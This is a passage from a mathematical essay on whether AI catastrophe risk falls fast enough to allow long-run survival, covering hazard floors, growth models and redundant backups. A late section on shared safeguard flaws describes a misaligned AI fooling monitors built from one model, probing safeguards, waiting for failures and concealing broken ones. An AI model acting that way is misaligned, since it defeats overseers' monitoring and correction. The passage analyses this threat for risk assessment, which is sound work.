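A finite total does not guarantee safety over any period people are likely to plan for. The hazard in the last row shrinks by a tenth of a percent each period. It passes the ratio test, so the chance of surviving forever is positive, but only about 1 in 23,000. The harmonic decline has an infinite total, yet it leaves an 86.6% chance of surviving a million periods. Its survival probability takes about 7 × 10²⁹ periods to fall to a half and about 10⁴³⁵ periods to fall to 1 in 23,000.

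Around period 9,100, the geometric hazard drops below the harmonic one and stays there. By then, almost all of the geometric path's total risk has already accumulated. Someone who cared mainly about the next million years should therefore choose the harmonic path, even though it makes catastrophe certain eventually.

The harmonic decline and 1%/n^1.01 are even harder to tell apart. Their survival probabilities differ by about a tenth of a percentage point after a hundred years, and by less than one point after a million. In the long run, the probability of survival falls to zero under the harmonic decline but stays above a third under 1%/n^1.01. The total risk on the second path is equivalent to about a hundred years at the initial 1% rate, and only about thirteen of those accumulate in the first million years.

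The tests can show whether the chance of lasting forever is zero, but they cannot rank two risk-reduction plans over a century. That requires adding up the hazards over the century. A plan that lowers the hazard quickly and then stalls might be better for everyone now alive than one that lowers it steadily but very slowly, even though only the second leaves any chance of lasting forever.

### No slowest safe decline

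The harmonic hazard 1/n fails and 1/n^1.01 passes, and dividing 1/n by a logarithm gives hazards closer to the borderline. (Periods start at 2 here, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.) By the integral test, 1/(n log n) still fails, because the area under its curve up to x grows like log log x, which increases without bound. Dividing by the logarithm again gives 1/(n (log n)²), which passes because the area under its curve beyond x is 1/log x, which shrinks to zero as x grows.

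If the hazard in period n is 1%/(n log n), with natural logarithms, catastrophe is certain eventually, but the survival probability takes so long to fall to a half that the number of periods has about 2.5 × 10²⁹ digits. If the hazard is 1%/(n (log n)²), the hazards sum to about 2.1% and the chance of surviving forever is 97.9%.

This refinement can continue indefinitely. Dividing by the logarithm of the logarithm as well gives another decline that is too slow, and squaring that last factor gives another that is fast enough. Hartman and Sprows (2002) recommend using the integral test to show calculus students that no series can lie on the boundary between a finite and an infinite total.

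Ash and Plaza (2020), in *No existe una serie convergente que sea la mayor* ("No convergent series is the largest"), give a one-page general proof of a result they credit to the mathematician Paul du Bois-Reymond. Given any list of hazards with a finite total, the proof constructs a slower-falling list whose total is also finite.

1. For each period, let R be the sum of that period's hazard and all later ones. Because the total is finite, R shrinks towards zero.
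2. Divide each hazard by the square root of its own R. Since R tends to zero, this multiplies later hazards by larger and larger factors, without limit. The new list therefore falls more slowly than the old one.
3. Draw each new hazard as the area of a bar. Its width is the old hazard, covering the stretch of the horizontal axis from the next period's R to this period's R, and its height is 1 over the square root of this period's R.
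4. Every bar fits under the curve 1/√x. The area under that curve from zero to the first R is finite, namely twice the square root of the first R, so the new total is finite too.

Applying this procedure to Garwin's hazards gives a list that starts at about 4.5% and falls by about 10.6% a year instead of 20%. Its total is about 0.42, below the proof's limit of 0.45. If we scale the new list down to start at 1% again, its total becomes 0.095. Repeating the procedure then gives a list that falls by about 5.4% a year, and we can continue this indefinitely.

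There is thus no minimum speed at which a risk must fall. Showing that catastrophe is certain requires a decline with an infinite total and a reason to think that the actual hazard will stay above it. Showing only that the risk falls more slowly than 1/n², or than some other particular decline with a finite total, is not enough.

### Risk per deployment and risk per year

So far n has stood for a period of time, but people often measure progress in safety against something else, such as the number of flights, reactors or AI systems. Hellman's revolver analogy already mixed time with events, since it combined a trigger pull once a day with small wars and false alerts, which do not come at a fixed rate.

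If each new deployment of an advanced AI system is safer than the one before, so that the hazard of the k-th deployment is 1%/k, then the 94.9% in the harmonic row of the table is the chance of surviving a hundred deployments, not a hundred years. The chance of surviving a century depends on how many deployments it contains. At twenty deployments a year, there are two thousand, and the chance is 92.1%. If the cumulative number of deployments doubles every year, starting from one, the chance of surviving the century is about 50%.

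With yearly doubling, each year takes the number of deployments from some number N to 2N. The hazard for the year is therefore roughly

1% × (1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + ... + 1/(2N)),

which is one of the doubling blocks of the harmonic series. It is 0.5% in the first year of doubling, 0.58% in the second and 0.63% in the third, and it levels off at about 0.69%, or 1% times the natural logarithm of 2. The hazard per deployment falls towards zero while the hazard per year rises slightly and then stays put. At that level the survival probability halves every hundred years. This is the same harmonic decline that needed 7 × 10²⁹ periods to bring survival down to a half, and doubling every year reaches that many deployments in 99 years.

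Deployments could not double every year for a century, since the total would exceed 10³⁰. Growth would have to slow, and the yearly hazard would then start to fall. If the number of new deployments each year became constant, the yearly hazard would be roughly proportional to 1 over the number of years, which is again a harmonic decline. The chance of surviving forever would still be zero, though it might take a very long time for survival to become unlikely.

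As long as deployments continue forever, whether the total hazard is finite doesn't depend on whether we add it up by deployment or by year. Switching between them only changes how the same hazards are grouped. But a formula worked out per deployment can give the wrong dates if it is applied to years without conversion.

Small differences in the rate of learning also matter much more when deployments are growing fast. If the hazard of the k-th deployment is 1%/k^1.1 and deployments double every year, the yearly hazard eventually falls by about 7% a year, a geometric decline that easily meets the summability condition. If the hazard is instead 1%/k^0.9, the yearly hazard rises by about 7% a year. On a chart of risk per deployment, both lines slope down and look similar at first.

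The same problem arises if safety improves with the calendar instead of with the number of deployments. Suppose engineers cut the hazard of a typical deployment by 20% a year, as in Garwin's schedule, while the number of new deployments doubles every year. The yearly hazard is roughly the number of deployments multiplied by the hazard of each, so it is multiplied by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 each year, an increase of 60%. To bring the yearly hazard down by 20% a year, engineers would have to cut the hazard of each deployment by 60% a year. If each new AI system carries 20% less risk than last year's, the yearly hazard falls only if the number of new systems grows by less than 25% a year.

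## Checking for a floor the hazard never falls below

Catastrophe is certain in the end if a small part of the risk never shrinks, even if the rest shrinks by a fifth every year. That constant part is a floor under the hazard. If the hazard in every period is at least some fixed ε > 0, the chance of surviving any one period is at most 1 − ε. The chance of surviving N periods is then at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows, however small ε is.

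Suppose the yearly hazard has two parts. One starts at 2% and shrinks by a fifth each year, and the other stays at 0.1% forever.

| Year | Hazard in that year | Survival with the floor | Survival without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37% | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% | 90.4% |
| Forever | – | 0 | 90.4% |

The floor is less than a twentieth of the first year's hazard of 2.1%, and for a while it is almost impossible to detect. By the tenth year, the hazard has fallen by more than four-fifths, to 0.37% with the floor and 0.27% without it. Nobody could measure the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe precisely enough to tell these apart.

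A slowing decline is weak evidence of a floor. With the floor, the hazard falls by 19% after the first year, 15% after the tenth and 4.5% after the twentieth. But a harmonic decline, which has no floor, falls by a similar 4.8% after the twentieth year, and a 1/n² decline also slows down, though its total is finite. To show that a floor exists, we need a reason why part of the hazard cannot fall any further.

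### Recurring spikes

A floor makes catastrophe certain, but catastrophe can also be certain without one. The harmonic decline has no floor, yet its cumulative hazard is infinite. The cumulative hazard is also infinite if the hazard is 1% in years 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero in all other years, because each of these infinitely many years adds 0.01. The chance of surviving the first k of them is 0.99ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

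Only six spikes occur in the first million years, and the chance of surviving them is 94%. The survival probability stays above a half until the 69th spike, in year 10⁶⁹. The average yearly hazard over the first million years is six in a hundred million, and it falls towards zero over longer spans. Neither a low average nor a long run of safe years shows that the total hazard is finite. If the hazard returns to some fixed positive level infinitely often, the total is infinite, however far apart the returns are.

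The spells of danger that Cappelen and colleagues expect would follow this pattern, though they would come far more often. The spells can continue forever only if dangerous new capabilities keep arriving, so they will stop if there are only so many to discover. Cappelen and colleagues call AI systems' ability to improve "potentially unlimited", which is a much stronger assumption than they need for the few thousand years they discuss.

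### Several sources of risk

If two independent sources have hazards a and b in the same period, their combined hazard is a + b − ab, which is at least the larger of the two and at most their sum. The same bounds hold for any fixed number of sources, even if they are not independent. The combined hazards therefore have a finite total over all periods exactly when each source's hazards do, and a single source with an infinite total makes catastrophe certain.

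For example, suppose the hazard from misaligned AI starts at 5% a year and halves every year, while the hazard from deliberate misuse starts at 1% and falls by a fifth every year. The long-run survival probability is then about 86%. Adding accidents in AI-controlled weapons, at a constant 0.01% a year, reduces it to zero, even though they contribute only 0.01 of a total hazard of about 0.16 over the first century. People who want to protect the next hundred years should therefore mostly work on the first two sources, although the third matters far more over a hundred thousand years.

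In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) estimated in dollars how much the other sources of risk matter. (*Ethics* published it in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.) He used a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which assumes that spending $250 billion cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level and that humanity would otherwise last a million years. With an expected 0.02 such catastrophes per century, saving a year of human life costs 12.5 cents in the model.

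Thorstad then assumed that all existential risks total 20% per century. The cost rose to $50, because people who escape the biological catastrophe can expect only a few more centuries before something else destroys them. If the spending reduces biological risk for only one century, the cost is $250.

### The "perpetual safety machine"

Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can keep advanced AI safe forever. When asked in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years, he compares controlling it to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers may do a good job with the next few models, he says, but the systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and come into contact with malevolent people.

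The victim of an ordinary hack can get a new password or credit card, but humanity gets only one chance with an existential risk. Yampolskiy concludes that safety would require the most complex software ever written to be free of bugs on the first try and to stay that way for a hundred years or more.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses a group of language models to break arguments from the podcast into their premises, including unstated ones. It identifies an unstated premise in Yampolskiy's argument that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. He also argues that formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it. This applies especially to systems that can rewrite themselves, since they could store parts of their code elsewhere.

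Long-run survival does not require a guarantee of permanent safety, because a hazard can stay above zero forever and still have a finite total. Yampolskiy's conclusion, as Koçak and colleagues state it, is that nobody can give such a guarantee, and he is right if any hazard remains at all. But if verification can approach certainty without reaching it, the hazard might approach zero in the same way, and then there would be no floor.

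*On Controllability of AI* quotes a similar argument, that bugs, hacking and hardware failures will leave us with a "probabilistically safe system" at best. Such a system might be good enough, depending on how the probabilities change over time.

The analogy with perpetual motion has the same weakness. A spinning wheel eventually stops because friction drains its limited energy. If an engineer could halve the energy lost on each successive turn, the total loss would be finite, and a wheel that started with more energy than that would never stop. No engineer can keep halving the loss forever, and perhaps no safety researcher can keep reducing risk in this way either. But the existence of some friction does not establish that improvement is limited.

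Yampolskiy also makes the stronger claim that defences against AI systems will eventually fail. When Fridman suggests that people could anticipate and defend against AI attacks, as they do in cybersecurity, Yampolskiy replies that "we can definitely keep up for a while" but not indefinitely. He argues that the gap in intelligence will at some point be too large, and that an attacker needs to find only one weakness. If he is right, the hazard will eventually rise, and catastrophe will not require small risks to accumulate over thousands of years. This argument depends on a forecast that AI systems will overcome every defence, including defences that use other AI systems.

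The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes the opposite forecast. Koçak and colleagues report his view that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. He expects, for example, that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. Koçak and colleagues find that the two men agree on the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. The two disagree about matters such as how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

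Even if LeCun is right about countermeasures, the gap between each breakthrough and its countermeasure is dangerous, so the hazard could spike repeatedly. His argument might justify confidence about the next few decades. For the very long run, he would also need to show that these gaps become less dangerous quickly enough.

### Which reasons support a permanent floor

People will always make mistakes, but the hazard can still fall, because it also depends on how likely each serious mistake is to get past the remaining safeguards and cause irreversible harm. If the rate of mistakes is steady, human error creates a floor only if that chance stays above some fixed positive level. Suppose the operators of AI systems make a hundred serious mistakes a year, forever, and each initially has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. The hazard in the first year is then about 0.1%. If the chance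 per mistake falls by a fifth each year, the hazards over all years add up to only about 0.5%.

Malicious users are harder to guard against because they look for any remaining weakness. Yampolskiy mentions terrorists and doomsday cults that have tried to kill as many people as possible. He also suspects that people have made every large language model do something its developers did not intend. Fridman objects that there is a big leap from such misbehaviour to harming billions of people. Yampolskiy replies that the damage will grow with the systems' capabilities.

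This is a good reason to expect attacks to continue and become more dangerous if defences do not improve. But a permanent floor would require the yearly chance of a successful attack to stay above some fixed level. If a malicious group attacked every year but each attack was 20% less likely to succeed than the last, the yearly chances of success would add up to a finite total. The evidence from today's language models covers how often safeguards fail now, and we can't use it to estimate how quickly that rate could fall over centuries.

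New developers could create a floor even if every developer learns quickly. Suppose one new developer starts work each year, and the hazard from its systems starts at 0.1% a year and halves every year. Each developer's hazards add up to 0.2% over all time. But each year's total includes one developer in its first year, one in its second, and so on, so the yearly hazard rises towards 0.2% and never falls. The combined hazard is not summable even though each developer's is, because the number of developers keeps growing.

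This argument assumes that each newcomer starts with the same hazard. If each one started with a hazard a fifth lower than the previous newcomer's, all their hazards would add up to about 1%. Newcomers therefore need to inherit safety methods and use them. The race that Cappelen and colleagues describe might make that less likely, because each developer keeps the rewards of its work while everyone shares the risk.

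The usual argument that people cannot perfect safety methods shows only that the hazard will stay above zero, and it could do so while still falling toward zero. A limit on how reliable all safeguards combined can become would be a better argument for a floor, but the floor would also require people to keep running systems that could cause the catastrophe.

Cappelen and colleagues expect this to happen, because they think developers will respond to safety by building something more powerful. They also suggest that giving up a little control may yield a large gain in power. Suppose developers accept a hazard of 0.05% a year and use every improvement in safety to build more powerful systems until the hazard returns to that level. Safety research would then make AI more powerful without making the world safer, and 0.05% would be a floor.

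This seems the best argument for a permanent floor, because it explains why the hazard might never fall below some level even if safety methods can improve without limit. But it assumes that the level of risk people accept never falls towards zero. Cappelen and colleagues support it by observing that developers have not stopped at systems with almost no chance of causing serious harm. That is some evidence that developers will give up safety for power. It is weaker evidence about how they would behave if they believed the next step could kill everyone, since people may become more cautious as the stakes rise, as Carlsmith argued.

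A ban would remove the hazard while it held, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that one would last. They point out that none of their examples of societies learning from accidents, such as the end of airship development after the Hindenburg disaster, has shaped technology for a thousand years. This is a weak objection, since the Hindenburg burned in 1937 and their other examples, such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, are more recent. But if bans kept failing and each failure brought the same danger, bans would only make the spikes in hazard less frequent.

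There may also be no recurring danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, argues that the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, which people incur once by taking a step, however long it takes. If superintelligence is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, it may never kill us. The critique concedes that some risk could persist unless a benign system gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

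So there are good reasons to think that the hazard is above zero now and could stay there for a long time. But none of them establishes a permanent floor without a further assumption about how people will behave, and how well safety methods will work, indefinitely.

### How long "in the end" is

Even with a floor, catastrophe may be far off. Suppose the hazard is exactly ε in every period, and let T be the average number of periods up to and including the one in which catastrophe happens. One period always passes, and with probability 1 − ε it passes without catastrophe, leaving an average of T more periods. So T = 1 + (1 − ε)T, which gives T = 1/ε, and halving the floor doubles the average wait.

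| Constant yearly hazard | Average wait | Even chance of catastrophe by | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | year 69 | 36.6% | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | year 693 | 90.5% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | year 6,932 | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | about year 693,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% |

The second row is the human extinction risk assumed in the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government. *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts the Review's figure for a century as plausible but finds the implied chance of surviving 10,000 years, less than 1 in 22,000, much too low. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the Review's estimate is at least ten times too high, which would put the risk in the third row or below.

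In the earlier example, where a 0.1% floor lies under a hazard that starts at 2% and shrinks, the average wait for a catastrophe is about 900 years. Removing the shrinking part entirely would raise it to 1,000 years, while halving the floor would raise it to about 1,800. But over the first century, removing the shrinking part helps more, raising the chance of survival from 82% to 90%, compared with 86% for halving the floor.

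Thorstad asks how low the risk must be for humanity to last a billion years. He is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers a future in which Earth has a population of a billion for that long, or about 10¹⁶ future lives in total. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives.

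Thorstad replies that this cut is much larger than it sounds. Lowering the total risk over the billion years by that amount means humanity must have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving all ten million centuries. If r is the risk per century, (1 − r) raised to the power of ten million must therefore be at least 10⁻⁸. Thorstad gives the highest r that meets this condition as about 1.6 in a million, although solving his equation gives about 1.8 in a million. He cites estimates of 15% to 20% for the current century, about a hundred thousand times higher.

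| Chance of surviving a billion years | Highest constant risk per century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 540,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 50% | 1 in 14 million |
| 90% | 1 in 95 million |

Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2 requires only a further 27-fold reduction in the risk per century, much less than the hundred-thousand-fold reduction needed to reach 1 in 100 million.

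The calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk could start higher and fall later. For a 1 in 100 million chance of survival, the hazard rates over the billion years can add up to about 18.4. A century with a 20% risk adds only 0.22 to this total. Several such centuries would still be compatible with this chance of survival, provided that the risk then fell to about one in a million per century and stayed there.

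Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, responds to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in the comments on an Effective Altruism Forum post about it. He accepts the paper's arithmetic but argues that Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance that risk will fall so far, and that the intervention under discussion need not cause the fall. He adds that such low risks occur in nature, since the nautilus family has lasted about 500 million years.

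The nautilus is a selected example, however. If a thousand families each faced a risk of 1 in 100 million per year, about seven would last as long as the nautilus has by luck, even though their risk was ten times the level Ord has in mind. Ord makes a stronger point when he agrees with Thorstad that people must bring risk down and then keep it down.

### Natural risks are a floor too

One might object that this argument also applies to natural risks. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions could wipe out humanity too, and their yearly risk does not seem to be falling to zero on its own. If that risk has a permanent floor above zero, human extinction is eventually certain even if nobody builds another AI system.

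This is correct if the catastrophe is extinction from any cause. Natural risk then adds up to an infinite total over time, so the long-run survival probability is zero however safe AI becomes. The summability test would have the same result for a harmless technology as for a dangerous one. Asking about catastrophe caused by AI is therefore more useful, since people can decide what AI systems to build and how.

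Here, each year's hazard is the probability of an AI catastrophe that year, given that humanity has survived everything so far. If these hazards add up to a finite total, there is a positive chance that AI will never cause a catastrophe. If they never fall below a positive floor, AI will eventually cause one unless something else ends humanity first.

We can calculate whether an AI catastrophe or a natural one is likely to come first. Suppose AI has a constant yearly hazard ε, natural causes have a constant yearly hazard ν, and the two never strike in the same year. Let P be the probability that AI comes first. In the first year, AI causes a catastrophe with probability ε. With probability 1 − ε − ν, nothing happens and the chances are the same the next year. So P = ε + (1 − ε − ν)P, which gives P = ε/(ε + ν).

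If natural causes had a one in a million chance of ending humanity each year, an AI floor of one in a thousand would make it 99.9% likely that AI ended humanity first. That probability would fall to 50% with an AI floor of one in a million, and to 1% with a floor of one in 100 million. An AI floor far below the natural one would therefore hardly matter, even though its yearly risks still add up to infinity.

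Cappelen and colleagues note that sophisticated AI could make humanity less likely to die by other means, even as it adds a danger of its own. Suppose all other causes of extinction come to 0.02% a year. If AI cut them to 0.005% but added a permanent floor of 0.01%, the total would fall to 0.015%. The average wait until extinction would then rise from 5,000 years to about 6,700, even though AI would be the cause two times out of three.

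## What could make the hazard fall fast enough

Long-run survival is possible only if something keeps lowering the hazard forever, and quickly enough for its total over all time to be finite. Growing wealth might have this effect if people spend more and more of it on safety. Engineers might keep adding independent safeguards, so that a catastrophe would require more and more of them to fail at once. Or the danger might last only for a particular period, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI.

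### Richer societies buying safety

People who are already rich gain little from becoming slightly richer, and they have a lot to lose. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) builds an economic model on this observation. In the model, technology improves at a steady rate, and each improvement lets people consume more but also makes the world more dangerous. A planner decides what fraction of possible consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for a system that detects new diseases.

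If A is the level of technology and x is the fraction that people keep, then consumption is A × x and the hazard rate is proportional to

A^α × x^β,

where α is positive and β is larger than both α and 1. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling A then doubles the hazard if people go on consuming the same fraction, while halving the fraction cuts the hazard to a quarter. So if technology doubled and people consumed only as much as before, the hazard would fall by half. Because β is larger than α, progress always gives people this option. Otherwise they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as destroying civilisation by other means.

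How much safety the planner buys depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ, defined so that when consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. If γ is 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. If γ is above 1, it is worth less to the rich person, and there is a limit to how well off anyone can be, however much they consume.

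Once the planner starts buying safety, the benefit of consuming 1% more must equal the harm from the added risk. If consumption is C, the benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ). The harm is proportional to the hazard times V, the value of the whole future that a catastrophe would destroy. The hazard is therefore proportional to C^(1−γ)/V. Consumption grows exponentially in the long run, so γ determines how this ratio changes.

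- If γ is above 1, V levels off, because there is a limit to how well off people can be. C^(1−γ) shrinks exponentially, and so does the hazard. This is a geometric decline, and its total is finite.
- If γ is exactly 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1, while V grows like the logarithm of C, and therefore in proportion to time. The hazard falls like 1/t, a harmonic decline with an infinite total.
- If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as C^(1−γ). The ratio settles at a positive level, so the hazard has a floor.

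The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if γ is above 1. The table shows results from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas for several values of γ, assuming that technology grows by 2% a year and the planner discounts the future by 2% a year.

| γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | levels off at 0.5% a year | 0 |
| 1 | about 1/t per year after t years | 0 |
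| 1.1 | falls by about 0.1% a year | above 0 |
| 1.5 | falls by 0.4% a year | above 0 |
| 2 | falls by about 0.7% a year | above 0 |

The simulation uses γ = 1.5 and starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is roughly the present. The hazard is then about 0.1% a year. It rises to nearly 0.2% around year 100, when people start to give up consumption for safety, and falls from then on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that problems such as pollution first grow and then shrink as a country gets richer. From year 75 onwards, the chance of surviving forever is about 65%.

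That figure is illustrative, since some of the values were chosen to make the curve easy to see. It corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.43, which is what would accumulate over about 400 years at the year-75 rate. Much of the risk lies far in the future because the hazard declines slowly, halving only about every 170 years in the long run.

### What the model needs from people

Two hundred years after the simulated people start to buy safety, they consume less than a tenth of what their technology would allow. They accept this sacrifice because they are still more than four times as rich as when they started.

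Whether real people would do the same depends on γ, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. That evidence comes from people at roughly today's incomes. In the simulation, consumption grows about 3,000-fold in a thousand years, and a finite total hazard depends on γ staying above 1 at that level and every higher one. If γ drifted down to 1 as people became extremely rich, the hazard's decline would become harmonic and the chance of lasting forever would be zero. The evidence therefore supports a falling hazard over the next century or two better than it supports a finite total.

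Technology also has to keep growing quickly. If γ is 1.5 but A grows only as a power of time, tᵏ, then the hazard falls as a power of time, and its total is finite only if k is above 5. If k is 4, technology improves 16-fold every time the elapsed time doubles, but catastrophe is still eventually certain.

A further assumption is that a single planner makes all the decisions and makes them well. In reality, rival firms and governments make the decisions about dangerous technology. A country that fears its neighbour may keep building dangerous systems however rich it becomes, because falling behind seems worse than the added risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the similar point that a lack of coordination could prevent people from reducing the risk. Its calculations use hazards that rise with consumption, either in proportion to the logarithm of consumption or towards an upper limit.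 If consumption keeps growing, the total hazard is infinite in both cases.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster progress is fatal because safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. The hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is 13.5%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. They concede that faster growth could raise the overall risk if policy is bad enough for long enough, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy is far from optimal.

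Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model also allowed for failure. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of that version, includes his warning that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and the returns to research diminish rapidly. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review with input from Trammell, found some common objections weak and others strong, and advised readers not to change their views much because of the paper. The newer model is simpler and has clearer conditions, but it still shows only that rational spending could produce a finite total, and nobody has shown that actual spending is on such a path.

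### How many copies are enough

Backups can also improve safety. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider an entity that keeps N copies of itself in different places. Each copy has probability µ of failing in each period, independently of the others. Any surviving copy can replace the lost ones before the next period begins, so the entity disappears only if all N copies fail in the same period, which has probability µᴺ.

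If the number of copies, N, stays constant, so does the hazard, and the entity is certain to disappear eventually. N must therefore grow, but it can grow slowly. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that logarithmic growth, N = log_a(t), is enough if a is between 1 and 1/µ. This means adding one copy each time the elapsed time grows by a factor of a.

Suppose µ is 0.1, so each extra copy divides the hazard by ten. With a = 2, the owner has one copy in the first period, two copies for the next two periods, three for the next four, and so on. These stretches add 0.1, 0.02 and 0.004 to the cumulative hazard. Each adds a fifth as much as the one before, so the total is 0.125.

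With a = 20, the owner has one copy for 19 periods, two for the next 380 and three for the next 7,600. These stretches add 1.9, 3.8 and 7.6 to the total hazard. The amount keeps doubling, so the total is infinite. In general, each stretch lasts a times as long as the one before, with a hazard µ times as high, so it adds aµ times as much. The total is therefore finite exactly when a is below 1/µ.

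| A new copy each time the elapsed time grows by a factor of | Copies in the millionth period | Hazard falls roughly like | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1/t^3.32 | 88% |
| 5 | 9 | 1/t^1.43 | 44% |
| 10 | 7 | 1/t | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 1/t^0.77 | 0 |

After a million periods, the difference between a good chance of lasting forever and none is therefore only about fifteen copies. Replacing lost copies matters more than starting with many. If an owner starts with ten copies and never replaces any, the chance that any remain after a hundred periods is about 0.03%.

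Eubanks considers a faster schedule for preserving computer data. The owner starts with one hard drive, adds another every year and rebuilds any that fail. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing everything is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on, so the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever. Most of the danger comes at the start, when there are only a few drives. Starting with five drives would raise the chance of lasting forever to 94%.

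If the copies are also becoming more reliable, a fixed number of them may be enough. Suppose each copy's chance of failing in period n is 1/(n + 1). One copy alone is certain to fail eventually. Two independent copies both fail in period n with probability 1/(n + 1)², the same probability as in the earlier example, where the chance of lasting forever was 50%.

If the owner replaces lost copies in every ordinary period, three copies are enough even when each one's hazard falls only like 1/√t, because the chance of losing all three then falls like 1/t^1.5. Sandberg and Armstrong say that the number of copies must still grow if each copy's hazard falls more slowly than 1/t, but their argument measures time in periods that lengthen as the hazard falls, so the owner replaces lost copies less and less often.

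### When all the copies fail at once

All these results assume that the copies fail independently, but slow growth in the number of copies can still be enough if some of them fail together. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population in which a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate. If r is one half, the owner needs about twice as many copies, and logarithmic growth is still enough. If dependence squares the number of copies needed, growth like the square of a logarithm is enough.

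Eubanks points out that any constant yearly chance of losing all the copies at once, known as common-mode risk, makes eventual loss certain however many copies there are. His example is a giant comet hitting the planet. Under such a risk, neither his own schedule of adding one drive a year nor logarithmic copying can prevent eventual loss.

Common-mode risk also limits what extra copies can achieve in the short run. Suppose µ is 0.1 and each period carries a 0.1% chance of an event that destroys every copy. The hazard is about 10% with one copy, 1.1% with two, 0.2% with three and 0.11% with four. With a hundred copies it is still 0.1%. After the first few copies, the owner should spend money on preventing the shared disaster instead of making more copies.

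Some common-mode risks come from the copying system itself, which might, for example, fail to detect a lost copy or replace it with a faulty one. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest having several independent copying systems, and further systems to maintain those. But they expect common-mode risks from outside the scheme to dominate eventually, and expanding the scheme will then no longer help. In the very long run, matter might become too unstable to store information, which they call the ultimate common-mode risk.

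### Safeguards that share flaws

Safeguards around an AI system resemble copies if a catastrophe requires all of the safeguards to fail at once. Deploying more AI systems raises the risk, because a failure in one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues expect small risks to build up in this situation.

Suppose six AI monitors watch a powerful system, and each misses 10% of the system's attempts to escape human control. If the misses are independent, only one attempt in a million gets past all six. But if the developers built the monitors from the same underlying model, one deception might fool them all. If 1% of attempts did this, about ten thousand times as many would get past all six as if the misses were independent. Adding a seventh monitor of the same kind would make almost no difference.

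Unlike a hard drive, a misaligned AI system might also look for weaknesses in its safeguards. It might test them, wait until several were out of order, or conceal that one had stopped working. The copying results assume that someone notices each failure and corrects it before the rest fail. Concealment would undermine both the monitoring and the repairs.

The results are still a useful guide to what safety engineers would need. They would need few safeguards, since twenty are enough for a million periods in the example with a = 2. But the safeguards would have to fail for unrelated reasons, and the engineers would have to keep finding new ones. A physical limit on a data centre's power supply, for example, has few causes of failure in common with an AI monitor that reads another system's outputs. Two monitors from different companies may share many causes of failure if the companies use similar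 training data and methods.

With redundancy, long-run survival therefore depends on the flaws that safeguards share. If the yearly chances that a shared flaw defeats every safeguard add up to a finite total, enough independent backups can keep the total risk from other failures finite too. If that yearly chance never falls below some positive level, long-run survival has zero probability however many backups are added.

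Settlements on other planets could also serve as backups for humanity as a whole. They would probably fail independently if the danger were an asteroid, but a hostile AI system might be able to reach all of them.

Eubanks contrasts surviving by making many independent copies with surviving by being smart. A civilisation that cannot copy itself in this way has to keep getting better at predicting and avoiding dangers forever. He sees a difficulty with this strategy if the civilisation can modify itself, and links it to the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop. A civilisation could restrict itself to changes whose effects it can check, so this difficulty doesn't prove that the hazard must stay high.

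### A dangerous period that ends

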